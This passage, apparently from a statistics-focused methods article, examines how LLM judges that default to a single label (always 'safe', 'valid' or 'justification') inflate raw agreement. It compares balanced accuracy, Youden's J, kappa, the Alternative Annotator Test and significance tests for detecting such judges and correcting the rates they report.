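The Meta researchers also tested the measures on simulated judges in 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. For each scenario, they randomly drew each judge's recall of violations and false-alarm rate between 0 and 1, and each model's true violation rate between 1% and 50%. Every judge then labelled responses from all five models. The best judge was the one whose reported violation rates put the most pairs of models in the right order.

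Separately, the judges labelled a validation set with known labels, and each measure picked the judge with the highest score on that set. (*Balanced Accuracy* gives two sets of sample sizes for this run: 200 responses per model with 800 validation items in the main text, and 2,000 of each in the appendix.)

| Measure used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
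| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Raw agreement | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 of "violation" | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Picking a judge at random would succeed about a third of the time, so all four measures were useful. The last column is more informative because five models form only ten pairs, so two good judges can easily tie, and picking the "wrong" one then loses no accuracy. By this standard, choosing a judge by raw agreement lost twice as much accuracy as choosing by balanced accuracy.

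When the researchers lowered the share of violations in the validation set from 30–70% to 0.5–5%, the loss from using raw agreement more than doubled, while the loss from using balanced accuracy rose only slightly. Adding labels improved every measure's results up to about 1,000 or 2,000 items and made little difference after that. Balanced accuracy did better than the other measures at every size they tried.

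The simulated judges are not much like real ones, though. The simulation drew the two rates independently, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real judges tend to resemble one another, as the feedback judges did, with high recall on the common label and low recall on the rare one. The simulation is good evidence that balanced accuracy is the safer choice on skewed data, but its advantage may be larger or smaller for real judges.

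### Rare labels and precision

Giving rare labels equal weight also makes the score depend heavily on a few items. According to *Balanced Accuracy*, rare classes with few or unreliable labels can make the measure volatile. Judge C's recall of 80% is measured on ten unsafe responses. A different answer on one of them would move its recall by 10 percentage points, its balanced accuracy by 5 and its raw agreement by 1. A 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 49% to 94%.

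*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) gives a more extreme case. LLMs labelled the implicit stance of financial texts on a five-label scale from −2 to +2, and only two texts in the test set had the label −2. One measure was accuracy on a model's worst label. Changing the answer on one of those two texts moved this score by 0.5, and nearly all of the differences in the score depended on whether the model got either text right. Balanced accuracy is more stable because it averages over the five labels, but the same change would still move it by 0.1. When the study dropped worst-label accuracy and another measure whose scores had reached their limit, disagreement between measures about model rankings fell by about a third.

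A label that almost never occurs causes a related problem. On the consistency criterion in *SummEval*, the experts' majority score was 4 on fewer than eight of the 1,600 summaries. Those few summaries, if any exist, determine a fifth of a judge's balanced accuracy. If there are none, the label's recall is undefined and researchers have to drop the label, which changes *k* from 5 to 4. On an ordered scale, they can instead merge a rare label with a neighbouring one, but they should do so before they see the judges' scores.

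Wrong reference labels can lower balanced accuracy more than raw agreement for the same reason. Suppose people mislabel two of the 90 safe responses as unsafe. A judge that is right about all 100 responses has a raw agreement of 98%, but its recall of "unsafe" is 10 out of 12, so its balanced accuracy drops to 0.92.

Balanced accuracy also ignores precision. Judge F has the higher score, but two-thirds of its flags are wrong, and that share would be higher if violations were rarer. The Meta researchers recommend also looking at the confusion matrix and the error rates for each label, and note that some safety teams will care most about high recall on violations.

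Reweighting makes little difference for pairwise comparisons in random order and without ties, because the two labels are about equally common and balanced accuracy is nearly the same as raw agreement. If the judge can also answer "tie", the three labels are rarely balanced, so the weighting matters.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

The Alternative Annotator Test, by Calderon and colleagues, gives a yes-or-no answer to whether an LLM can replace human annotators. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

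1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well the LLM matches the remaining annotators and how well the excluded annotator matches them. For categories, this is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label.
2. The LLM wins the item if it matches at least as well as the excluded annotator, and the annotator wins if the reverse is true. A tie is a win for both. The share of items that each one wins is its advantage probability.
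3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the LLM's advantage probability is higher than the annotator's minus an allowance, *ε*. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the LLM is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

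A judge that always gives the same label can pass the plain test. If the annotators always agree with one another, this judge ties with them on every item that carries its default label and loses on the rest, so it trails each annotator by the share of items with other labels. With an allowance of 0.2, it can pass whenever its default label clearly covers more than 80% of the items.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and point out that an LLM that always answered 5 would pass on *SummEval*'s consistency scores. Mistral-v3, whose scores were nearly constant, passed with an average advantage probability of 0.87 and beat all three experts. GPT-4o had an average advantage probability of 0.44 and beat none.

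Their remedy is inverse-probability weighting. When the test compares the LLM with one annotator, the majority label of the other annotators serves as the reference label. An item with reference label *y* gets the weight

*π* = (number of items) / (number of items with reference label *y*).

Writing *W* = 1 for an item that the LLM wins and *W* = 0 for one it loses, the weighted advantage probability is

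sum of *π* × *W* / sum of *π*,

and the annotator's is calculated in the same way. The t-test then compares the weighted gap between the annotator and the LLM with the allowance:

*t* = (weighted gap − *ε*) / (*s* / √*n*′), where *n*′ = (sum of *π*)² / (sum of *π*²).

Here *s* is the weighted standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and *n*′ is the effective sample size, which is smaller than the number of items because a few heavily weighted items now determine the result. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

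Calderon and colleagues publish no results for the weighted version, but the three judges from the earlier example illustrate its effect. If three experts label the 100 responses and always agree, each judge's weighted advantage probability equals its balanced accuracy.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to each expert, plain | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Plain test (*ε* = 0.2) | passes | passes | fails |
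| Gap to each expert, weighted | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Weighted test (*ε* = 0.2) | fails | fails | fails |

The two nearly useless judges pass the plain test, and the only good one, Judge C, fails. With weighting, the two nearly useless judges fail, but so does Judge C. Its weighted gap is below the allowance, but the 100 responses have an effective sample size of only 36, which is too small to establish that the true gap is below it. Judge C would need about 1,300 responses in the same proportions to pass.

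The 50 to 100 items that are enough for the plain test are therefore far too few for the weighted test when labels are very skewed. If labels were distributed as they are in the consistency scores, 100 summaries would have an effective sample size of about 14, below the minimum of 30 that Calderon and colleagues set for a t-test.

With only three annotators, leaving one out for the test means the remaining two have no majority whenever they disagree. If a random draw settles the label, as in the proof that accompanies the test, it also determines the item's weight. On the consistency scores, an item that the two experts labelled 5 and 2 would count about 13 times as much if the draw gave 2 rather than 5.

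*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets where no annotators share a common set of items. It checks whether agreement within a panel stays at least as high when an LLM's label replaces one human label. LLM judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations.

Low agreement among people can help a constant judge in any test of this kind. Suppose 95% of responses are safe and each annotator mislabels 10% of responses at random. Two annotators then agree on 82% of responses, but a judge that always answers "safe" agrees with each of them on 86%. Replacing an annotator with this judge would therefore raise the panel's raw agreement.

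On a dataset with known correct labels, *AltRA-Test* approved 8 of the 9 LLM set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is a good record, but accuracy is raw agreement with the correct labels, so the result can't show whether a set-up must label any rare cases correctly to pass.

### A score designed against over-centralisation

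*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) uses the term "over-centralization" in a study of how well people and LLMs explain their answers to multiple-choice questions. Two experts and six LLMs sorted 920 explanations into four types. A "commentary" states a choice and gives a reason, a "justification" adds evidence, and an "argument" also uses emotional or persuasive language. An explanation that lacks the basic parts is labelled "none".

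| Evaluator | None | Commentary | Justification | Argument | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0 | 293 | 406 | 221 | |
| Expert 2 | 5 | 264 | 229 | 422 | |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 107 | 685 | 114 | 0.476 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 222 | 561 | 128 | 0.464 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 126 | 742 | 47 | 0.444 |
| Mixtral | 5 | 240 | 654 | 21 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3.1 | 87 | 47 | 450 | 336 | 0.405 |
| Command R+ | 4 | 20 | 894 | 2 | 0.346 |

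Command R+ labelled 97% of the explanations "justification". The researchers had first scored the LLMs with a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. On the more detailed version of that measure, Command R+ scored highest of the LLMs at 0.866, close to the two experts' agreement with each other of 0.878. Partial credit hid the default because "justification" lies between the two other common types. If every one-step miss earned 67%, the credit the scheme gives for confusing a commentary with a justification, a judge that always answered "justification" would score about 0.78 on the types alone.

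Galvan-Sosa and colleagues therefore added a weighted F1 score to penalise "over-centralization on a single label". It averages the F1 of the four types with the weights

*w* = *λ* × (share of the label among the experts) + (1 − *λ*) × (share of the label among the six LLMs).

By this score, GPT-4o came first of the six and Command R+ fell to last. The researchers then used GPT-4o to evaluate 4,140 more explanations. But GPT-4o also called 74% of the explanations justifications, compared with 44% and 25% for the experts.

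Unlike inverse-probability weights, these weights are larger for common labels. If the LLMs share a default label, their frequent use of it increases its weight. "Justification" made up 35% of the experts' labels and 72% of the LLMs' labels. A judge that always answered "justification" would score about 0.17 with *λ* = 1, when only the experts' shares matter, but about 0.37 with *λ* = 0. The researchers do not state which *λ* they used.

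Command R+ came last because the experts spread their labels over three types, so its low F1 on two of them pulled its score down. Even exact raw agreement would have revealed the problem, since the label counts show that Command R+ can have matched one expert on at most 47% of the explanations and the other on at most 28%.

On a skewed set, the penalty nearly disappears. With *λ* = 1, the constant Judge A would score 0.85, Judge B 0.87 and Judge C 0.88. With *λ* = 0 and label shares averaged over the three judges, B and C would tie at 0.89, 0.01 ahead of A. The weighted F1 was adequate for the data in *Rubrik's Cube*, but it is unreliable when the judge's default is also the most common human label.

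### Penalties based on label rates

One could multiply raw agreement by a penalty for using one label too often, but each of the penalties below has a different flaw. They are illustrations, not proposals from the literature.

A penalty could depend on how far the judge's label rates are from prevalence:

raw agreement × (1 − distance between the label rates).

With two labels, the distance is the absolute difference between the judge's rate for "safe" and the true rate. Judge A gets 0.90 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81. Judge C uses "safe" 10 points too rarely, so it gets 0.86 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.77. The constant judge, A, still ranks higher. The more common its default label is, the closer its label rates are to the true rates, so the penalty is smallest on the sets where raw agreement is most misleading.

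A penalty based on the entropy of a judge's labels, which is 0 bits for a constant judge, is more severe. Multiplying raw agreement by entropy gives Judge A a score of 0 and Judge C a score of 0.62. But a perfect judge labels 90% of these responses safe, so its entropy is 0.47 bits and it scores 0.47, less than the 0.50 for a judge that tosses a coin. The penalty lowers the score for any skew, including the skew that a correct judge must reproduce.

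Capping the penalty solves that problem. The capped version divides the judge's entropy by the entropy of the reference labels and treats any ratio above 1 as 1. A perfect judge now gets 1, Judge C 0.86, Judge B 0.27 and Judge A 0. However, the judge that flags ten responses at random is not penalised and keeps its expected raw agreement of 0.82.

Entropy is more useful as a separate check, which is how Bellibatlu and colleagues used it. They also counted the labels each judge used. On the five-point coherence scale, 13 of their 25 judges used all five scores and the other 12 used four.

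The penalties above don't fail for lack of information. With two labels, raw agreement and the two sets of label rates are enough to reconstruct the whole confusion matrix. They fail because they multiply raw agreement, which already includes credit that a judge can earn without reading the items. A sound measure has to subtract that credit first. Youden's J does so. If *a* is raw agreement, *e* is the chance agreement that kappa uses, and *p* is the prevalence of one of the two labels, then

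J = (*a* − *e*) / (2*p*(1 − *p*)).

The numerator is the judge's agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the value a perfect judge would reach on the same items. For Judge C, the ratio is 0.12 / 0.18 = 0.67.

### Testing the measures

These failures suggest three requirements for a measure that penalises a default label. Judges that ignore the items should all get the same low score, whether they always give one label or assign labels at random. A perfect judge should get the maximum score however unevenly the labels are distributed. The score should also stay reasonably stable when few items have the rarer labels.

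The next table checks the measures discussed so far against the requirements. The first four columns of scores use the set with 90 safe and 10 unsafe responses, and the random judge's scores are expected values. The last column uses a set with 98 safe and 2 unsafe responses, and a judge whose only error is missing one of the unsafe responses.

| Measure | Always "safe" (Judge A) | Flags 10% at random | Judge C | Perfect judge | Misses one of two unsafe |
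|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.99 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.98 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.99 |
| F1 weighted by prevalence (*λ* = 1) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Agreement × closeness of label rates | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Agreement × entropy | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Agreement × capped entropy ratio | 0 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.57 |
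| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |

Only kappa, balanced accuracy and J meet the first two requirements. None of them is stable in the last column, and no other measure could meet all three. If a constant judge's labels on the *r* rare items are corrected one at a time, the judge is perfect after *r* corrections. Over those corrections, a measure that meets the first two requirements must rise from its lowest score for uninformative judges to full marks. At least one correction must therefore raise the score by at least 1/*r* of that range, which is half the range when there are two rare items.

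Youden's J rises in equal steps, which keeps the largest step as small as possible, whereas kappa's first step in this example is 0.66. The only real way to fix the instability is to use a test set with more rare items.

For two labels, J is therefore the best single score in the table for exposing a default, and its rescaled version does the same for more than two. A report of J also needs the number of items behind each recall, because J does not show whether a recall rests on two items or 200, and the precision of the rare label, which J does not measure.

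## Detecting a default label in a validation study

A study that checks a judge against reference labels usually holds enough information to expose a default label. The researcher can run five checks in this order:

1. Compare the judge's label rates with prevalence.
2. Read the recall of every label off the confusion matrix.
3. Compare the judge with the best constant judge on the same items.
4. Compute the entropy of the judge's labels and of the reference labels.
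5. Test whether the two sets of label rates differ by more than chance would explain.

The table shows the results of the checks for the three judges from the first example, which has 90 safe and 10 unsafe responses. The last column is for a fourth judge that flags ten responses at random, one of which is unsafe.

| Check | Judge A (always "safe") | Judge B (finds 1 of 10 unsafe) | Judge C (finds 8 of 10 unsafe) | Flags ten at random |
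|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rate of "safe" (true rate 90%) | 100% | 98% | 80% | 90% |
| 2. Recall of "unsafe" | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 3. Raw agreement, compared with always "safe" | equal | equal | 4 points lower | 8 points lower |
| 3. Youden's J (always "safe" scores 0) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3. Shuffles that do at least as well | 100% | 19% | 0.002% | 67% |
| 4. Entropy (reference labels 0.47 bits) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
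| 5. McNemar's test, *p* | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |

The random flagger passes checks 1, 4 and 5 perfectly, while Judge C, the only useful judge, has the wrong label rate and a significant test result. The recalls show that Judge C is useful. The label rates then distinguish Judge B, which has a default, from the random flagger, which guesses without one.

### What the first four checks catch and miss

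Label rates show which label a judge may be defaulting to, but not whether its labels carry information, and a default to a very common label barely changes them. Refusals and "cannot assess" verdicts need their own column because a judge can default to those too. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of LLMs that diagnose students' difficulties in maths tutoring, keeps "not applicable" as a regular label for this reason. Dropping those cases would remove the evidence on whether a model withholds a diagnosis when the transcript doesn't support one.

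Recall is the most direct check, if the researcher checks it for every label. In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), judges label whether a response meets each constraint in an instruction as "yes", "partial" or "no". Their F1 was high on "yes", lower on "no" and by far the lowest on "partial", so some judges with competitive overall accuracy did poorly on macro-F1. Recall's main weakness is that it may be based on very few items.

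The third check needs the best constant judge under the same measure, which may not be the one that gives the most common label. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, asked seven LLMs to find money laundering in simulated bank transactions, a third of which were illicit. Always answering "benign" gives the best raw agreement on this set, 66.7%, but an F1 of 0 on "illicit". Always answering "illicit" gives an F1 of 50.0% and a recall of 100%. Without examples in the prompt, the LLMs had F1 scores between 45.8% and 50.2%, and six of the seven caught at least 97.8% of the illicit transactions because they flagged nearly everything. However, the prompts didn't mark which transaction to classify, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models could do the task.

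A shuffle test shows whether a judge's score could be luck. The researcher randomly reassigns the judge's labels among the items many times and counts how often the shuffled labels agree with the reference labels at least as well as the original ones do. Judge B has a higher J than a baseline that labels every item "safe", but 19% of shuffles score at least as high as B, so its score could be luck.

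*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a shuffled baseline and the best predictor that has no access to the content. The second baseline matters most for pairwise comparisons in random order, where any constant judge scores only 50%. In MT-Bench, a predictor that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, matched 67.4% of the human votes. A judge that matched 65% would beat every constant judge but do worse than this predictor.

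Entropy adds nothing to the label rates when there are only two labels, but it is more useful with several because it reduces their spread to one number. In Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' study of explanations, the two experts' labels had entropies of 1.54 and 1.57 bits, compared with 1.14 for GPT-4o's and 0.21 for Command R+'s. But entropy doesn't depend on which label is which, so a judge that called 90% of responses unsafe would have the same entropy as reference labels that are 90% safe. A low value is also hard to interpret without a reference entropy, as on Bellibatlu and colleagues' coherence scale.

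### Testing whether the label rates differ

With two labels, a judge's label rate differs from prevalence only if it makes different numbers of misses and false alarms. McNemar's test uses the items on which judge and reference disagree. If the underlying label rates were the same, each disagreement would be equally likely to be a miss or a false alarm. Judge A has ten misses and no false alarms. The chance of a split that lopsided in either direction would then be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002.

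For larger numbers of disagreements, researchers use an approximation. With *b* misses and *c* false alarms, the statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

which they compare with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

The exact test can't detect even a judge that always gives the same label if the sample has five or fewer items with other labels, because the smallest possible *p* is then 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06. In a very large sample, even a trivial difference in label rates is statistically significant.

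A significant result also doesn't mean that the labels are poor. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) gives the counts for two people who sorted 300 records of responses to AI incidents into categories:

| Category | Both assign it | Only first | Only second | Neither | Kappa | McNemar's *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access management | 34 | 5 | 18 | 243 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Conflict-of-interest protections | 1 | 2 | 7 | 290 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

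The *p*-values follow from the published counts. The annotators agree well on access management but use the category at different rates, so the test is significant. On conflicts of interest, they agree on only one of the ten records that either of them assigned to that category, yet the test is not significant.

The Stuart–Maxwell test extends the comparison to three or more labels. Suppose people and a judge label 100 pairwise comparisons:

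| Human label | Judge: "A" | Judge: "B" | Judge: "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40) | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| B (40) | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Tie (20) | 2 | 2 | 16 |

The judge answers "A" 24 times and "B" 24 times, so it falls 16 short on each. The third difference follows from the other two, so the test leaves it out and computes

statistic = *d*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*d*, with *d* = (16, 16).

*V* is a table of estimated variances and covariances. Its diagonal entry for a label is the human count plus the judge's count, minus twice the number of items to which both give that label. For "A" that is 40 + 24 − 2 × 20 = 24, and the entry for "B" is the same. The off-diagonal entry is minus the number of items that one rater labels "A" and the other labels "B", here −4. The statistic is 512 / 20 = 25.6. With two degrees of freedom (the number of labels minus one), *p* is about 0.000003, so the excess of ties is not due to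 sampling chance.

A larger statistic doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) used the test to compare how often three LLMs chose to decide a clinical case, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. Qwen disagreed with GPT on 61.5% of cases and with Gemini on 50.5%, but the statistic was slightly larger for Qwen and Gemini (93.2 against 89.0). The study compared the models with one another, so its significant results show that they chose the three options at different rates, but not which model chose one too often.

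When one label is already suspected of being the default, merging all the others and running McNemar's test is simpler. *Agreement Is Not Validity* does this for the label "not applicable".

### Flags for degenerate judges

In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set explicit limits beyond which they call a judge degenerate. Their judges are vision-language models that decide from pictures whether an agent in a simulated grid world completed its task. For each successful run, the researchers create a failed one by changing something in the world, such as removing the goal, and replaying the same actions. Half of these paired runs are therefore failures, and the simulator supplies the correct labels.

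The researchers apply three flags before they interpret a judge's stability:

- All-fail: the judge accepts fewer than 10% of the genuine successes.
- Success-biased: it accepts more than 90% of the genuine successes and more than 90% of the altered failures.
- Low activation: it accepts at least one genuine success but fewer than ten.

The third flag concerns a score that measures the share of a judge's accepted successes for which it also rejects the altered twin. GPT-5.4 accepted only one of 18 successes and rejected that run's twin, so its score would be a perfect 1.0 from a single pair. The score is undefined if a judge accepts no successes.

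GPT-5.4 labelled everything a failure on this task, whether it saw the frames as one combined image or as separate images. Qwen3-32B was biased towards success when it saw the combined image, and accepted every success and every altered failure.

The limits flag only near-constant judges. Given separate images, Qwen3-32B accepted 67% of the successes and was not flagged, but it never accepted a success while rejecting its twin, so its Youden's J can't have been above 0. Judge B would not be flagged either, because it accepts exactly 90% of unsafe responses and the rule requires more than 90%. The typical programming-feedback judge, which accepts 75% of invalid comments, would also not be flagged.

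With so few runs, one verdict can also change a flag. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was flagged as all-fail when it accepted one success with the combined image, but not when it accepted two with separate images. Each flag describes a judge in only one set-up. On another task, where judges also saw a successful reference run, GPT-5.4 accepted 75% of the successes and rejected half of the altered failures.

### Why repeatability is no defence

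Zhang, Wang and colleagues apply their flags first because a judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable. GPT-5.4 was the most consistent of the ten judges, giving the same verdicts for combined and separate images every time, because it rejected almost everything. Judges rarely repeat their verdicts perfectly. Anichkov and colleagues cite a study in which three identical runs of one judge differed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs, even with randomness in the output switched off. Ranking by repeatability would place a constant judge above that one.

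A stability test also needs edits that change the correct label. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the form, such as the word order, and should not affect the verdict. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, for example by turning "some" into "all", and should change the verdict. Three people checked what each edit did to the claim.

The researchers took a graded score from each of seven judges and set the cut-off so that the verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, it stayed the same after 94.5% of them but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that mattered. A researcher needs both figures because a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on the harmless edits and 0% on the edits that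 mattered, while one that changed its verdict after any edit would score the reverse.

This test can find a judge that ignores the relevant content even when its label rates look normal. A judge that fails the test doesn't necessarily have a default, because it can miss an edit and still give different labels to different items. The test also works only when a small edit can change the correct label, which is easier to arrange for a factual claim than for the overall quality of an essay.

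### When a coefficient is undefined

If both raters give every item the same label, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0/0. Chen and colleagues report kappa as 0 in such cases, while Nitarach and colleagues report it as undefined.

How an undefined kappa is handled can change an average a good deal. In a small check by Nitarach and colleagues, three people rated 28 LLM explanations on four criteria. The three-rater kappas were −0.01, 0.10, 1.00 and undefined, the last because all three raters passed every explanation. The average is 0.36 if the undefined value is dropped, 0.27 if it counts as 0, and 0.52 if it counts as 1 on the grounds that the raters never disagreed.

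None of these averages is very informative. The kappa of 1.00 arose because the researchers gave all three raters the same computed score on that criterion. The other two kappas average 0.045, and one of them comes from a criterion on which the raters were unanimous about 27 of the 28 explanations.

Kappa values that are defined but close to zero cause the same problem. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Gemini 3 Flash's average kappa over four criteria is 0.30, but it would be 0.61 without the two near-zero values for rare violations.

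How to score a judge that gives every item the same label depends on whether the reference labels vary. If they do, the judge has failed to distinguish items that differ. Its kappa is 0, and its phi coefficient, which is undefined, should also count as 0 in any average. Many programs skip undefined values when averaging, which would remove the criteria on which the judge defaults. A judge with a phi of 0.50 on three criteria and a constant label on a fourth would then average 0.50 instead of 0.375.

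If the reference labels don't vary, the items can't show whether the judge can recognise any other label. A score of 0 would wrongly count this as a failure. It is better to leave the value undefined, report the number of items with each label, and state how many criteria the average covers.

### How many rare items a study needs

The precision of a recall depends on the number of items that truly carry the label. A Wilson interval is a confidence interval that remains reasonable for small samples and for recalls near 0 or 1. For a recall *r* measured on *n* items, its 95% limits are

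(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For Judge C, *r* is 0.8 and *n* is 10, which gives the interval mentioned earlier, 0.49 to 0.94. A judge that misses half of all unsafe responses could plausibly produce this result.

| Unsafe responses in the sample | Interval if the judge finds 80% | Upper limit if it finds none | Random sample needed if 10% are unsafe | If 1% are unsafe |
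|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% | 28% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 61–91% | 13% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 7% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 4% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 74–85% | 2% | 2,000 | 20,000 |

About 60 unsafe responses are enough to measure a recall of 80% to within 10 points. Fewer are needed to expose a constant judge, since a judge that detects none of 25 unsafe responses already has an upper limit of 13% on its recall. These figures assume independent responses. If several responses come from the same prompt, the uncertainty is larger, and the researcher should resample whole prompts when computing the interval.

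### Oversampling the rare label

When 1% of responses are unsafe, labelling 10,000 of them to find 100 unsafe ones is wasteful. A researcher can instead include a larger share of the rare items and weight each item by one divided by its chance of selection.

Because the simulated transactions came with labels, Nitarach and colleagues could keep all 1,251 illicit transactions from one test set and only 2,502 of about a million benign ones, which reduced the number to classify by a factor of 271. Recall of "illicit" needs no correction because the reduced set contains every illicit transaction, but precision does because illicit transactions make up a much larger share of that set. Labelling every transaction illicit gives a precision of 33.3% on the reduced set and 0.123% at the original rates.

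The same correction matters for a good judge. With Judge C's recalls, precision would be 86% on a balanced sample but about 6% in deployment if 1% of responses there are unsafe. The recalls apply in deployment only if the unsafe responses in the sample are typical. Responses found with a keyword search, for example, may be unusually easy to recognise.

Usually nobody knows the reference labels before people supply them, so researchers sample by the judge's own labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, used an LLM to check whether other judges' explanations identified the error in an answer. It accepted 622 of 700 explanations and rejected 78. A human annotator then labelled all 78 rejected explanations and 42 of the accepted ones:

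| | Human accepts | Human rejects |
|---|---|---|
| LLM accepts (42 of 622 sampled) | 42 | 0 |
| LLM rejects (all 78) | 10 | 68 |

Raw agreement on the sample is 110 / 120 = 91.7%. To estimate it for all 700 explanations, Li and colleagues weighted the agreement in each row by that row's share of the total:

0.889 × 100% + 0.111 × 87.2% = 98.6%.

An LLM that accepted everything would score about 90% by the same calculation, so the checker seems to do clearly better than one that always gives the same label.

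Recall of bad explanations matters most for detecting a default to "accept", but the estimate of it is fragile. The annotator labelled only 42 of the 622 explanations the judge accepted, so each stands for about 15. If the annotator had rejected one of them, estimated recall would have dropped from 100% to 82%. Because the annotator rejected none, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad explanations among those accepted is 8.4%, or about 52 of the 622, which would put recall near 57%. Labelling all the rejections measures false alarms well, but finding the misses of a judge that accepts too readily requires labelling more of the explanations it accepted.

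A second judge can help locate those misses. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) had DeepSeek and Claude label the same 3,000 responses. An author then labelled all 252 responses on which they disagreed and 252 of the 2,748 on which they agreed. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the author on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%. By the author's labels, DeepSeek tended to reject good answers and Claude tended to accept bad ones. If two judges share a default, however, the misses they have in common all fall among the agreements, and this design labels only about one in 11 of those.

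Showing the annotator the judge's verdict can undermine any of these designs. Li and colleagues treat their kappa of 0.83 as an upper bound because their annotator could see the LLM's labels. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, the author worked without seeing either judge's verdict. Anichkov and colleagues also hid the verdicts, fixed their judge before any human labels existed, and didn't revise it afterwards. Fixing the judge in advance prevents a developer from adjusting it until it agrees with one set of labels, which on a skewed set could simply mean pushing it towards the most common label.

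## What a defaulting judge does to reported rates and comparisons

Most people who run an LLM judge want a rate, such as how often a model's answers are valid or its responses are unsafe. They usually report the uncorrected share of items that the judge gives that label. A judge that defaults to one label distorts both this figure and comparisons between models.

### The measured rate

The formula behind the regression for the programming-feedback judges gives the rate that any two-label judge reports. With *g* again as the true share of valid outputs, and *s* and *t* as the judge's recalls of "valid" and "invalid",

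measured rate = *g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *t*) = (1 − *t*) + J × *g*,

where J = *s* + *t* − 1 is Youden's J. If the judge has the same recalls on two models, the term 1 − *t* cancels when we subtract one measured rate from the other:

measured difference = J × true difference.

*Balanced Accuracy* derives its case for choosing judges by J from this relation.

The typical programming-feedback judge has recalls of 96% and 25%, which give a J of 0.21. The table compares it with a good judge and one that always gives the same label.

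| True share valid | Good judge (recalls 95% and 95%) | Typical feedback judge | Always "valid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 75% | 100% |
| 60% | 59% | 87.6% | 100% |
| 80% | 77% | 91.8% | 100% |
| 100% | 95% | 96% | 100% |

For two models with true rates of 60% and 80%, the feedback judge's reported rates differ by only 4.2 points instead of 20. The judge reports at least 75% for any model, even one whose outputs are all invalid.

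*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates several kinds of judge bias and notes that a bias of the same size in both groups cancels in a comparison. A default label biases the two groups by different amounts. The feedback judge overstates the weaker model's rate by 27.6 points and the stronger model's by 11.8, which biases the comparison toward the weaker model.

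### Leaderboards, safety rates and before-and-after tests

Shrinkage alone doesn't change the order of models on a leaderboard, but it makes them look more alike, so sampling noise is more likely to change their order. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point gap at the usual 5% significance level needs about 80 outputs from each model if humans label them, or about 820 if only the feedback judge does. The typical feedback judge would shrink the nine-point spread among the models in that study to less than two points, with reported rates ranging from 93.2% to 95.0%.

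Unsafe responses are usually rare, which makes the distortion harder to notice. Suppose a judge defaults to "safe", catches 25% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones. It would flag 4% of responses from a model that is always safe and 6.1% from a model that is unsafe 10% of the time. The second model's reported unsafe rate is about one and a half times the first's, even though the first produced no unsafe responses.

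Suppose the developer retrains the second model and cuts its unsafe responses from 10% to 5%. The measured rate drops only from 6.1% to 5.05%. With 1,000 responses before and 1,000 after, that drop is about one standard error, so the developer would probably conclude that the retraining had no clear effect.

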